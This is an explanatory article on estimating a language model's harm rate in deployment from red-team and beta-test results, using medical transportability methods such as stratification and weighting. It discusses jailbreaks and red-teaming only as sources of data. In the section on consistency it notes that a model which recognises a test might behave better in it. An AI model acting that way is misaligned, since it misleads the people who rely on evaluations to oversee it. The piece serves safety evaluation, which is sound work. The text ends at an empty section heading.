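# Estimating a deployed model's harm rate from red-team and beta-test results: when weighting for selection into testing costs more than it corrects

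## What is a deployment harm rate, and why do test results misstate it?

The deployment harm rate of an AI model is the share of its conversations after release in which it gives a harmful response. Developers want to know this rate before release, so they have to estimate it from tests. Two common tests are red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find prompts that make it misbehave, and beta testing, in which a limited group gets early access and uses the model for its own purposes. Neither group is a random sample of later users, so the rate in a test can be several times the rate after release. For prompts that a developer picked because they cause trouble, it can be several hundred times the rate after release.

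Medical researchers have a similar problem, because the patients who enrol in a trial differ from the patients whom doctors later treat. Statisticians have methods for applying a trial's result to another population, such as giving more weight to the kinds of patient the trial had too few of. In principle, the same methods can turn a model's test results into an estimate of its harm rate in deployment. But unequal weights make an estimate noisier, and past some point the added noise causes more error than the original bias did.

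### A rate of what, and by whose judgement

A harm rate is the share of conversations in which a fixed grading procedure marks the model's response as harmful. The test sample consists of n conversations from red-teaming or a beta test, with distribution p_R. The target traffic consists of the conversations the model will have after release, with distribution p_T. Nobody can observe the target traffic in advance, so m conversations with an earlier model usually stand in for it.

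A model's harm rate depends on the mix of queries it receives. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a language model to write 25 rewordings of harmful queries and found that rewording alone could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. More generally, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the "attack success rate" that red-teamers report as an estimate of a quantity in some population of attacks. That quantity depends on the mix of attack goals, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success.

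A harm rate depends on whether it is a share of users, conversations or replies. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.07% of the users active in a given week but only 0.01% of messages. These figures measure signs of distress rather than harmful answers, but a harm rate would shift in the same way. Similarly, if each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, about 1% of ten-reply conversations will contain a harmful reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, count harms per 100,000 assistant turns and grade only the last reply. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, the standard tests also cover the final response, but simulated mental-health conversations get a grade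 for every response.

Repeated attempts inflate the measured rate further. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safety training. One method got a single response per prompt, while the other got 392 and counted as successful if the most promising one succeeded. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

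Then there is the grader, often another language model with written instructions. It misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones. If h is the true share of harmful responses, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured share is

measured share = TPR × h + FPR × (1 − h),

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the fraction of harmful responses the grader catches and FPR (the false positive rate) is the fraction of harmless responses it wrongly flags. For rare harms the false flags can swamp everything else. Take h = 0.29% and a grader that catches every harmful response and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the harmless ones: the measured share is 0.79%. In the GPT-5.5 tests, the model's score on hateful content came out below its predecessor's, and OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Human experts do not settle the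 matter either. When clinicians rated responses to mental-health conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

Defining the harm rate as the rate this grader would find in deployment avoids part of this problem. Even a poor grader then yields a well-defined number, though not a very useful one. The grader must stay the same between test and deployment, so Williams and colleagues freeze their grading prompts before release and rerun them afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets have all changed. Even a frozen grader may err more often on one kind of conversation than another. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks built from strings of gibberish provoke rambling answers that graders misclassify as successful attacks, and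 ordinary users rarely type such strings.

### How conversations get into a test

Red-teamers are instructed to cause failures, so the same software can look riskier when they test it than in normal use. The US standards agency NIST compared the two in a pilot, and its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) calls the normal use "field testing". NIST (2025) told its red-teamers to "break" the applications' guardrails, for example by getting a television guide to give away plot twists. Field testers only had to find out about a series, plan a meal or plan a trip. On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, all three example applications scored higher for guardrail violations under red-teaming than in field testing: 5.40 against 3.26 for the television guide, 4.24 against 2.50 for the meal planner, and 3.87 against 3.42 for the travel planner. These are index scores, not harm rates, and NIST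 also counted it as a violation when an application withheld something it was free to share.

Beta users volunteer or are invited. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a later model, quotes early testers including the legal-AI company Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street. A lawyer testing contract drafting will seldom bring up self-harm, so this kind of beta test could easily understate mental-health harms. A test open to volunteers might overstate them if it attracts people who already confide in chatbots. When a model is released gradually, the first traffic after launch also comes from a selected group. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got GPT-6 Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

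Other prompts enter a test because earlier models failed on them. OpenAI keeps a set of these, called challenging prompts, because its models had scored almost perfectly on the older tests, which could no longer show further progress. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe output on 17.8% of the harassment prompts in the set. On conversations resembling real traffic, OpenAI estimated the rate at about 0.056% of turns, roughly 300 times lower. For the previous model, GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an observed rate after release of 63.4 per 100,000 turns (0.063%), compared with 21.0% on the challenging prompts.

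OpenAI states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The tests suit other purposes. Red-teaming can simply show that a failure is possible, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, and a set of hard cases shows whether a new model handles hard cases better. It is a mistake to read the percentage as a forecast of the error rate in deployment.

A covariate is any recorded feature of a conversation or user, such as topic, language or account type. A covariate that affects whether a conversation enters the test sample is a selection variable. Selection into red-team and beta tests depends largely on who takes part and what they talk about, and a developer can record at least some of that. But the developer chose the challenging prompts because they had produced failures, and no list of topics will fully capture that criterion.

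### The same problem in medicine

Degtiar and Rose (2023), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give the example of a doctor who must use the results of a cancer trial to choose a treatment. The trial may have included no African American patients, while the doctor's clinic treats many. If the treatment works differently for them, the trial's average effect is wrong for the clinic, however carefully the researchers ran the trial. Degtiar and Rose call this error external validity bias. In AI testing, the test sample corresponds to the trial's participants, and the target traffic corresponds to the clinic's patients.

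*Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports that in RALES, the main trial of the heart-failure drug spironolactone, severe hyperkalaemia (a dangerously high level of potassium in the blood) occurred in 2% of patients on the drug and 1% on placebo. RALES patients were younger than patients in ordinary practice (65 years against 78), and a smaller share were women (27% against 50%), according to *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission*. After the trial was published, prescriptions rose abruptly, and so did illness and deaths from hyperkalaemia. The difference in patients was at least part of the reason. In one American study, 31% of patients did not meet the trial's entry criteria.

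Medical trials tend to understate harm. The analysis in *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events* suggests that trials systematically select people at lower risk of serious adverse events. Red-teams, by contrast, deliberately look for harmful behaviour. *Observed and expected serious adverse event rates in randomised clinical trials* describes a simple check for representativeness. In a perfectly representative trial, the rate of serious adverse events should be close to the rate of hospitalisation and death in the target population. The equivalent check for a model is to compare its harm rate in testing with its harm rate in production.

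A trial can mislead for reasons other than its mix of patients. Degtiar and Rose list differences in setting, in how staff deliver the treatment and in how researchers measure the outcome, and they note that most of the statistical methods address only differences in patients. Model tests have the same problem. OpenAI's estimates for GPT-5.5 leave out the safeguards that surround the model in its products, and OpenAI therefore expects lower rates in production. Reweighting the test conversations would not correct for the missing safeguards.

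### A beta test that overstates harm threefold

Suppose a developer beta-tests a chat model and collects 10,000 conversations. Many of the volunteers want to discuss sensitive personal topics, a far larger share than among ordinary users.

| | Share of beta test | Share of target traffic | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive personal topics | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Everything else | 60% | 90% | 0.1% |
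| **Overall harm rate** | **0.86%** | **0.29%** | |

The beta test contains 4,000 conversations on sensitive topics, about 80 of them harmful, and 6,000 on other topics, about 6 of them harmful. Its harm rate is therefore 86 in 10,000, or 0.86%. The same number of conversations from the target traffic would contain about 20 harmful ones on sensitive topics and 9 on other topics, a rate of 0.29%. The model behaves identically in both cases because the example assumes that its harm rate on a given topic is the same in test and deployment, which may not be true of real data.

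Topic is a shifted covariate here because its distribution differs between test and traffic, and it is also a harm predictor because the harm rate differs between topics. The error equals the difference in shares times the difference in harm rates, (40% − 10%) × (2% − 0.1%) = 0.57 percentage points, so it would be zero if either difference were zero.

That 0.57-point difference is the bias of the raw rate, which is the difference between the true rate and the average result the developer would get by repeating the same beta test many times. The results of those repetitions would also vary by chance. Their variance is the average squared distance from their own average, and its square root, the standard error, is in the same units as the rate. For a share p of n independent conversations, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.86% and n = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.09 percentage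 points.

A conventional 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.68% to 1.04%. This interval is narrow but lies well above the true rate of 0.29%, because it accounts for chance but not bias.

Mean squared error combines the two kinds of error by adding the squared bias to the variance. Its square root in the beta test is √(0.57² + 0.09²), or about 0.58 percentage points, nearly all of it from bias. More data of the same kind would hardly help, since a million conversations would cut the standard error to 0.009 points but leave the root mean squared error at 0.57. With only about 260 conversations, the standard error would be as large as the bias, and with fewer, chance would be the larger source of error. A method that reduces bias but adds variance improves the estimate only if it lowers the mean squared error.

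### One model's rate, or the gap between two

A deployment harm rate is how often a model does harm once it is deployed. It is closer to the outcome in one arm of a clinical trial than to the result trials usually report, which is how much better patients did on the treatment than on the alternative. Developers want to know the new model's harm rate and also whether it will do less harm than the old model. A test that is far too poor to estimate the rate can still be useful for comparing the two models.

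We'll call the model in the table A. If model B's harm rate is 0.05 points lower than A's on both sensitive topics and everything else, B's advantage is 0.05 points in both the beta test and deployment, because the skewed mix of topics doesn't affect it. If B's rate is instead half of A's on every topic, the ratio of their overall rates is the same in both settings, but the difference is 0.43 points in the beta test and about 0.15 in deployment. Topic is then an effect modifier, a covariate with which the difference between the two models' harm rates varies.

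A beta test can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model B has a harm rate of 1.5% on sensitive topics, which is lower than A's, and 0.2% on everything else, which is higher than A's. In the beta test, B's overall harm rate is 0.72% and A's is 0.86%, so B looks safer. In deployment, where only one conversation in ten is about a sensitive topic, B has the higher rate, at 0.33% compared with 0.29% for A.

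Williams and colleagues score forecasts separately on whether they got the direction of change right and on how close they came to the actual rate. In their figures for OpenAI's challenging prompts, the test tracked some changes in the production rate and missed others. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe responses to the harassment prompts rose by 11%, from 19.0% to 21.0%, and the production rate rose by 13%, from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000 turns. The test overstated the level by a factor of more than 300 but was about right on the change. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe responses to the violent wrongdoing prompts more than doubled, from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Chance may account for some of that, but anyone relying on the test alone would have expected the harm to become more common.

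## Which differences between testers and users must be adjusted for?

Beta testers differ from ordinary users in many ways, most of which don't matter. In the beta test that overstated harm threefold, correcting the mix of topics is enough to recover the deployment rate, because nothing else in the example affects it. With real data, a developer has to decide which covariates to adjust for and accept some assumptions that no adjustment can replace.

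### Three assumptions

Statisticians mostly state these assumptions for the effect of a treatment. The closest precedent for a harm rate is *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021), which examines how well a fixed model, such as a clinical risk score, will perform among new patients when researchers know those patients' covariates but not their outcomes. The paper measures performance by average squared error and shows that the same reasoning works for other measures. A harm rate is one such measure because it is the average score when harmful conversations count as 1 and all others as 0. The result holds even if the risk score is badly built, so a developer can apply the result without knowing why a language model misbehaves.

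Exchangeability is the assumption that, among conversations with the same covariates, test and deployment have the same harm rate. That is, h_R(x) = h_T(x), where x is a combination of covariate values and h(x) is the harm rate among conversations with that combination. As *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) points out, the assumption holds when the study is a random sample of the target population. Otherwise, it depends on whether x includes the right covariates. Suppose half of beta conversations involve role-play, compared with a tenth of conversations in deployment, and the model is more likely to give a harmful response when it is playing a character. Then the harm rate on sensitive topics is higher in the beta test than in deployment, so exchangeability fails if topic is the only covariate, but it may hold once the developer adds role-play.

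Positivity is the assumption that every kind of conversation in the target traffic had some chance of entering the test (p_R(x) > 0 wherever p_T(x) > 0). A beta test open only to adults violates it if teenagers will use the released model. If teenagers make up 15% of the traffic and the adults' harm rate is 0.29%, the overall rate would be 0.26% with a teenage rate of 0.1%, and 0.70% with a teenage rate of 3%. The beta test has no data on teenagers, so it can't show which figure is more likely. Positivity does not require the reverse, because conversations that occur in the test but never in the traffic get a weight of zero.

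*Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews the two usual responses when a group of users, such as teenagers, is missing from the testers. The developer could forecast the rate for adults only, which isn't the rate for all users, or not adjust for age, which is safe only if omitting it causes little bias. The paper proposes combining the statistical estimate with a simulation model. For a chat model, that might mean simulating conversations with teenagers, and the forecast would then be only as accurate as the simulation.

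Consistency is the assumption that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. For medical studies, Degtiar and Rose take this to require that treatment and outcome measurement be the same inside and outside the study, and that taking part have no effect of its own. AI tests can easily break this assumption. The tested model may lack the final product's safeguards or run with different developer instructions, and a model that recognised a test might behave better in it. Degtiar and Rose's version also rules out interference, where one participant's outcome depends on what happens to others. A jailbreak that spreads on social media after release breaks this condition because one user's discovery raises the harm rate in other people's conversations.

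Even if all three assumptions hold, the developer needs the correct target shares. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* adds the condition that the data behind those shares be free of measurement bias. Topic labels usually come from an automatic classifier. If it recognises a tester's blunt question about self-harm but misses an ordinary user's vague one, it will understate the share of sensitive conversations in the traffic.

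### Only shifted harm predictors cause bias

Under these assumptions the raw test rate is the sum of p_R(x)h(x) over all values of x, and the deployment rate is the sum of p_T(x)h(x). The bias of the raw rate is therefore

bias = Σ [p_R(x) − p_T(x)] × h(x).

If a covariate has the same distribution among testers and users, every bracket is zero. If the harm rate is the same at every value of the covariate, h factors out of the sum, and the brackets add up to zero because each set of shares adds up to one. Like topic, any covariate therefore causes bias only if its distribution differs between testers and users and it predicts harm. The table extends the beta-test example with three more covariates.

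| | Harm predictor | Not a harm predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Shifted** | Topic: 40% of the test and 10% of the traffic is sensitive. Bias of 0.57 points. | Account type: 80% of testers and 20% of users pay, with equal harm rates. No bias. |
| **Not shifted** | Language: more harm outside English, but 20% of conversations in both places. No bias. | Day of the week. No bias. |

Adjusting for account type would remove no bias and would make the estimate less precise, as Webster-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2024) found in simulations of the equivalent problem for treatment effects (*Variable selection when estimating effects in external target populations*).

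Sorting covariates one at a time like this works when they are independent, as in Webster-Clark and colleagues' main simulation. Real covariates are correlated. For example, if paying users seldom raise sensitive topics, their overall harm rate will be lower, and account type will appear to predict harm. But if paying and non-paying users have the same harm rate within each topic, adjusting for topic is enough.

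Two covariates can each be equally common in the test and in deployment and still need adjustment, because they may occur together more often in one than in the other. Suppose that in both the test and deployment, 10% of conversations are on sensitive topics and 20% are not in English. The model is harmful in 5% of conversations that are both sensitive and not in English, and in 0.1% of all others. If conversations with both features make up 2% of the test but 8% of deployment traffic, the harm rate is 0.20% in the test and 0.49% in deployment.

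Some covariates that seem worth adjusting for depend on the model's behaviour. Conversation length probably predicts harm, but conversations may be shorter with a model that refuses more often, so traffic from an earlier model doesn't show how long conversations with the new one will be. The topic of the first message and the type of account don't have this problem, because they are fixed before the model replies.

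### Three rules for choosing covariates

One rule is to adjust for every selection variable, a group that Egami and Hartman (2020), in *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results*, call the sampling set. This rule is attractive because a developer needs to know only how conversations got into the test, not what makes the model misbehave. Another rule is to adjust for everything that matters to the outcome, regardless of how people got into the test. For a treatment's effect, that means all the effect modifiers, which Egami and Hartman call the heterogeneity set. For a single model's harm rate, it would mean all the harm predictors.

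Both rules tend to include more covariates than necessary. Account type belongs to the sampling set if paying customers got the invitations, even if it has nothing to do with harm. Language belongs to the heterogeneity set because it predicts harm, even when testers and users have the same mix of languages. Egami and Hartman's alternative is a separating set, any set of covariates that makes selection independent of the outcome. For a harm rate, this is equivalent to exchangeability given those covariates. The sampling set and the heterogeneity set are both separating sets, but much smaller ones may exist.

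The paper illustrates this with a diagram of five variables, which can be applied to a beta test. Suppose admission to the test depends on people's employer, job and interest in sensitive topics, while harm depends on topic, language and type of task. Suppose also that employer and job affect harm only through the task, and that language is unrelated to admission. The sampling set is then employer, job and topic, and the harm predictors are topic, language and task. Topic and task alone are a separating set.

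This matters most when the target data include few covariates. Egami and Hartman reanalysed an experiment in Uganda that gave groups of young adults grants for training and starting a trade. The researchers had recorded more than 40 covariates for the 2,598 participants, but the household survey that described the target population contained only eight of them, and the original analysis adjusted for all eight. Egami and Hartman added the original researchers' view that the programme's effect varied with gender and initial savings, and found separating sets with an average of about four covariates. Standard errors fell for 14 of the 17 outcomes, and by about 16% on average across all 17.

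They then supposed that social connections and interest in business also affected who took part. The household survey recorded neither, so nobody could adjust for the full sampling set. For 12 of the 17 outcomes, they still found a separating set among the covariates in the survey.

Their method searches for such sets using only the experimental data. If the outcome in the test is unrelated to the selection variables once certain other covariates are fixed, those covariates form a separating set. A developer could use this method when its beta sign-up form records jobs and employers but its production logs record only topic and task. However, the form would have to cover every selection variable, and the check needs many harmful conversations. The beta test in the example has only 86, so a relationship between employer and harm could easily go undetected.

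A developer can also start from a theory of what causes what. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use selection diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and an extra node points at each variable whose causes or distribution may differ between the two populations. A diagram for the beta test would have an extra node pointing at topic and an arrow from topic to harm. Adjusting for topic is sufficient because it blocks the only path from the extra node to harm. This conclusion depends on there being no arrow from an extra node directly to harm, which means assuming that the model responds to a given topic in the same way in testing and deployment. Drawing the diagram doesn't make that assumption true, but it makes the assumption explicit so that other people can dispute it.

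### A rate needs more covariates than a difference

Most of this literature is about treatment effects, and some of its advice is wrong for harm rates. Webster-Clark and colleagues recommend adjusting for effect modifiers and avoiding other shifted covariates, but they note that estimating a rate, rather than a difference between rates, generally also requires adjusting for the outcome predictors, whether or not they modify the effect. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) prove in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that adjusting for all the shifted covariates that predict the outcome is enough to carry over the average outcome under each treatment, and that adjusting for the shifted effect modifiers is enough to carry over the difference. In their simulation, the outcome depends on six covariates. Estimating the rates requires adjusting for the four that are shifted, while estimating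 the difference requires only the two of those four that modify the effect.

The same example can be extended to two models, A and B, that answer the same beta-test prompts. Without role-play, the harm rate on sensitive topics is 2% for A and 1% for B, and both have a rate of 0.1% on everything else. Role-play raises each model's rate by 0.2 percentage points on every topic. Half of the beta prompts and a tenth of the target traffic involve role-play, whatever the topic, and the topic shares are the same as before.

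| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw beta test | 0.96% | 0.56% | 0.40 points |
| Adjusted for topic | 0.39% | 0.29% | 0.10 points |
| Adjusted for topic and role-play (true deployment rate) | 0.31% | 0.21% | 0.10 points |

Adjusting for topic alone overstates both models' rates by 0.08 points. Because the errors are equal, they cancel in the difference, so a developer who only wants to compare the models doesn't need to adjust for role-play. The developer still needs to adjust for topic, because B's advantage is one point on sensitive topics and zero elsewhere. Using the same prompts gives both models the same mix of topics. This is harder to do in long conversations, since a user's second message depends on the model's first reply.

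The result changes if the developer reports a ratio. B's deployment rate is 68% of A's, but adjusting only for topic gives 74%, so the ratio must also be adjusted for role-play. Conversely, a variable can modify the difference but not the ratio, as baseline risk does in an example Colnet and colleagues take from trials of blood-pressure drugs. Treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 for both low-risk and higher-risk patients, but this reduced the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second.

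Which measure is more stable depends on what changed between the models. If the harm rate halves on every topic, the ratio is constant, as in the earlier comparison of A and B. But a new fault that affects one conversation in a thousand regardless of topic adds almost exactly 0.1 percentage points everywhere, so the difference is nearly constant and the ratio varies. Colnet and colleagues make a related point with Russian roulette, which kills one in six of those who would otherwise have survived, and so raises the death rate less in a population where many people would have died anyway. At harm rates of 2% or less, this shrinking of the difference is negligible.

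Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, compare two assumptions a researcher can choose between. The first is that some measure of the effect, such as the difference or the ratio, is the same in both populations given the covariates. The second, stronger assumption is that the outcomes themselves are the same given the covariates, which requires accounting for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider the stronger assumption implausible in most studies, except where the investigators set the selection probabilities. A harm rate estimated from test results alone depends on that stronger assumption.

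A developer can work around an unrecorded difference such as role-play if an older model, A, is already deployed. Suppose the developer has measured A's harm rate in real traffic as 0.31%, with the same grader, and the beta test, adjusted for topic only, puts B's rate 0.10 percentage points lower. Subtracting gives the correct rate for B, 0.21%. This works without data on role-play only because role-play adds exactly the same amount to both models' rates. Huitfeldt and colleagues give a version of this calculation that uses ratios. With this approach, the developer needs to adjust only for the effect modifiers that differ between testers and users, rather than for every harm predictor that differs, but effect modifiers are hard to identify. Webster-Clark and colleagues note that the usual methods for telling them from other covariates perform quite poorly, and suggest treating anything that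 predicts the outcome as a possible modifier when avoiding bias matters more than precision.

The trial methods apply directly to one type of AI study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of people without it. AI access is the treatment, and the result is the difference in performance between the two groups. If the system helps novices more than experts and novices are overrepresented among participants, experience is a shifted effect modifier in the ordinary medical sense. Consistency can fail here too, since the provider may update the model during the trial.

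### Selection by failure and hidden intent

Red-teamers who submit only their successful attacks produce the same kind of data as OpenAI's challenging prompts: the outcome itself decides what enters the test. Let s₁ be the probability that a harmful conversation enters the test set and s₀ the probability that a harmless one does. Among conversations with covariates x, the share of harmful ones in the set is then

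h_R(x) = s₁h(x) / [s₁h(x) + s₀(1 − h(x))].

If harmful conversations are a thousand times as likely as harmless ones to enter the sample, a true harm rate of 2% appears as 95%, and a true rate of 0.1% appears as 50%. Adjusting for topic gives an estimate of about 55%, when the truth is 0.29%. Adjusting for more covariates doesn't help, because the same distortion occurs within every combination of their values. The developer could correct it by dividing the odds of harm by that thousandfold ratio, s₁/s₀, but only if it had recorded how many harmless conversations it left out. Pearl and Bareinboim's paper excludes this sort of problem. It covers natural differences between populations, not the ways researchers pick their samples.

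Selecting prompts because a model failed on them can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose many prompts each draw a harmful response 1% of the time, and testers keep only those that did so on the first try. Running the same model on the kept prompts again gives a harm rate of about 1%, so an unchanged model seems to have improved from 100%. Running both the old and new models afresh on the kept prompts removes this error, but the prompts still concentrate on the old model's weak spots, so a new model with just as many faults elsewhere would look safer.

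Intent raises a different problem because it is a good covariate that nobody has recorded. A nurse, a worried parent and a volunteer probing the model's limits might all ask how much of a medicine is dangerous, and the logs would show the same topic for each. Suppose half of the beta test's sensitive conversations come from people who are probing, with a harm rate of 3.8%, and the rest have a rate of 0.2%, which gives the 2% average that the developer observes. If only 5% of sensitive conversations in deployment are probes, the true rate on sensitive topics is 0.38%, and the overall rate is 0.13%, less than half the topic-adjusted estimate of 0.29%.

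The developer could try to guess intent from wording, but a stand-in for the real cause can mislead. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but the researchers have recorded only language skills, which vary with age. The trial's result should be left unchanged if New Yorkers only acquire those skills earlier, but adjusted if New Yorkers are older. The researchers can't tell from the recorded data which explanation is true. Similarly, blunter wording in a beta test might mean that more testers are probing, or only that testers write more bluntly.

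The remaining option is to try different assumptions about the missing covariate. In this example, if probes make up between 0% and 50% (the beta test's share) of sensitive conversations in deployment, the overall harm rate is between 0.11% and 0.29%.

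## How do stratifying, modelling and weighting carry a rate over to deployment?

Once a developer has chosen its covariates, it has two sets of data to combine. The n test conversations have covariates and grades, while the m traffic conversations, held with an earlier model, have only covariates. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, start from the same position in medicine, with outcomes for trial participants and only baseline characteristics for everyone else. The developer can estimate a harm rate for each kind of conversation and average those rates over the traffic, or reweight the test conversations until their mix matches the traffic.

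In the running example, the beta test has n = 10,000 conversations, 4,000 of them on sensitive topics. Suppose the traffic sample has m = 20,000 conversations, 2,000 of them on sensitive topics.

### Averaging harm rates over the traffic

Selection-variable adjustment starts by sorting the test conversations into cells, one for each combination of covariate values. If cell x contains n_x test conversations, its estimated harm rate ĥ(x) is the number of harmful ones divided by n_x. The developer then counts the traffic conversations in the same cell, m_x, and averages the harm rates using the traffic's shares:

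adjusted rate = Σ (m_x/m) × ĥ(x).

With topic as the only covariate, there are two cells, and the adjusted rate is 10% × 2% + 90% × 0.1% = 0.29%, which is the true deployment rate.

Statisticians call this post-stratification or standardisation, and Degtiar and Rose cite a use of it from 1972. The method needs only summary figures for each cell, so a developer could give an outside evaluator the topic shares of its traffic without handing over any conversations.

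However, the number of cells grows quickly with the number of covariates. Ten yes/no covariates make 1,024 cells, with fewer than ten test conversations in each on average. The beta test has only 86 harmful conversations, so most cells would show a harm rate of zero. Some cells would probably be empty. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, show that empty cells bias the estimate, because a cell without data adds nothing to the sum. This bias disappears quickly as the test grows. A cell that makes up 0.1% of the test population has a 37% chance of being empty in a test of 1,000 conversations, but less than a 0.01% chance in a test of 10,000.

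A harm model can take the place of the cells. This is a regression, typically a logistic one, that predicts the probability of a harmful response from the covariates. The developer fits it to the test conversations, uses it to predict a probability g(x) for every traffic conversation, and averages the predictions:

model-based rate = (1/m) Σ g(x_j), summed over the traffic conversations.

The regression can predict a rate even for a cell with no test data. Suppose the harm rate in English is 2% on sensitive topics and 0.1% on other topics, and the rate on other topics outside English is 0.2%. A logistic regression without an interaction term assumes that language multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor on every topic. It would therefore predict about 3.9% for sensitive conversations outside English, even if the test contained none. Statisticians call this borrowing strength from other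 cells. But if the chat model's safety training on self-harm was mostly in English, the true rate might be 10%, and a test without such conversations would not reveal the mistake. Degtiar and Rose warn that regressions extrapolate heavily where test and target overlap little, often without widening the confidence interval.

### Weighting the test conversations

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) gives each test conversation the weight w(x) = p_T(x)/p_R(x), without needing a harm model. The weight is 10%/40% = 0.25 for sensitive topics and 90%/60% = 1.5 for everything else, so the 80 harmful conversations on sensitive topics count as 20 and the 6 on other topics count as 9. The total is 29 in 10,000, or 0.29%.

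With many covariates, the developer can't read the two shares off a table, but it can train a classifier to tell traffic conversations from test conversations. Let q(x) be the probability that a conversation with covariates x, drawn from the pooled data, came from the traffic. The pool should contain about m × p_T(x) such conversations from the traffic and n × p_R(x) from the test, so the odds q/(1 − q) equal m p_T(x) / [n p_R(x)]. Multiplying by n/m removes the effect of the two sample sizes:

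w(x) = (n/m) × q(x) / [1 − q(x)].

In the example, the pool has 2,000 sensitive conversations from the traffic and 4,000 from the test, so the odds that a sensitive conversation came from the traffic are 0.5. Multiplying by n/m, which is also 0.5, gives a weight of 0.25. For other topics, the odds are 18,000 to 6,000, or 3, and the weight is 1.5.

Medical researchers usually use logistic regression as the classifier. The R program *Inverse probability Sample Weights* combines trial and cohort data and fits a logistic regression to both. It weights each cohort member to represent several people in the target population during the fit, instead of rescaling the odds afterwards.

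In an early medical use of such weights, Cole and Stuart (2010) analysed ACTG 320, a trial of HIV treatment that enrolled 1,156 American adults in 1996, to learn what its results implied for people in the United States infected with HIV in 2006. According to Degtiar and Rose, Cole and Stuart worked from counts of people by sex, race and age group. They estimated each person's probability of being in the trial by logistic regression and weighted by its inverse, as *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* describes. Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2017) derived weights from the odds instead, in *Transportability of Trial Results Using Inverse Odds of Sampling Weights*. Published applications are still few. A review, *Use of transportability methods for real-world evidence generation*, screened 458 records of articles published up to July 2023 and found only six that carried a treatment's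 effect over to a real-world population.

A developer with separate test and traffic samples needs to weight test results by the odds, q/(1 − q), despite the name IPW. Inverse probabilities, 1/(1 − q), would make the test match the two pooled samples rather than the traffic. In the example, a fifth of the pool is on sensitive topics, so inverse probabilities would give an estimate of 0.48% instead of 0.29%.

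The classifier should take only the chosen covariates as input. If it is given whole conversations, it may identify the traffic by the earlier model's style of reply, and the weights will then reflect that style rather than differences between users. Its probabilities also have to be accurate near 0 and 1. If it outputs 0.99 when the correct probability is 0.95, the odds are 99 instead of 19, and the weight is about five times too large.

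Researchers often normalise the weights to sum to one by dividing the weighted count of harmful conversations by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Otherwise, if the estimated weights averaged 1.2, a chat model that was harmful in every conversation would get a harm rate of 120%. Normalising keeps the estimate between 0 and 100% and makes the factor n/m unnecessary. With the raw odds of 0.5 and 3 as weights, the weighted harmful count is 58 and the weights sum to 20,000, which again gives 0.29%. *Causal Inference With Survey Data* (Liang and Wu, 2026) uses the same normalised form as the basis of its estimators for surveys and volunteer samples.

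### Full cells make the two methods identical

Suppose the developer estimates the weights from the same cells as the harm rates, and every cell that occurs in the traffic has at least one test conversation. The estimate of p_T(x) is m_x/m and the estimate of p_R(x) is n_x/n, so every test conversation in cell x has the weight (m_x/m) × (n/n_x). Let y_i be 1 if test conversation i is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let k_x be the number of harmful conversations in cell x. Then

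(1/n) Σ w(x_i) y_i = (1/n) Σ (m_x/m) × (n/n_x) × k_x = Σ (m_x/m) × (k_x/n_x).

Because k_x/n_x is the cell's harm rate ĥ(x), the last expression is the adjusted rate from stratifying. The two methods therefore give the same number in every sample, not only on average. Normalising the weights changes nothing, because they already sum to n. Colnet and colleagues rewrite the weighted estimate of a treatment effect in the same way.

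The identity helps to explain why estimated weights can be better than the true ones. Suppose the developer knows that its invitations produce 40% sensitive conversations on average, but by chance 4,100 of the 10,000 in this test are sensitive. At the usual harm rates, about 82 of those would be harmful, along with about 5.9 of the rest. The true weights of 0.25 and 1.5 would give 0.2935%, which is slightly too high because the test contained more sensitive conversations than average. Weights estimated from the actual 41% give the correct 0.29%. Colnet and colleagues prove that, in large samples, estimating the test's shares never increases the variance and usually lowers it.

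### What happens when cells are nearly empty

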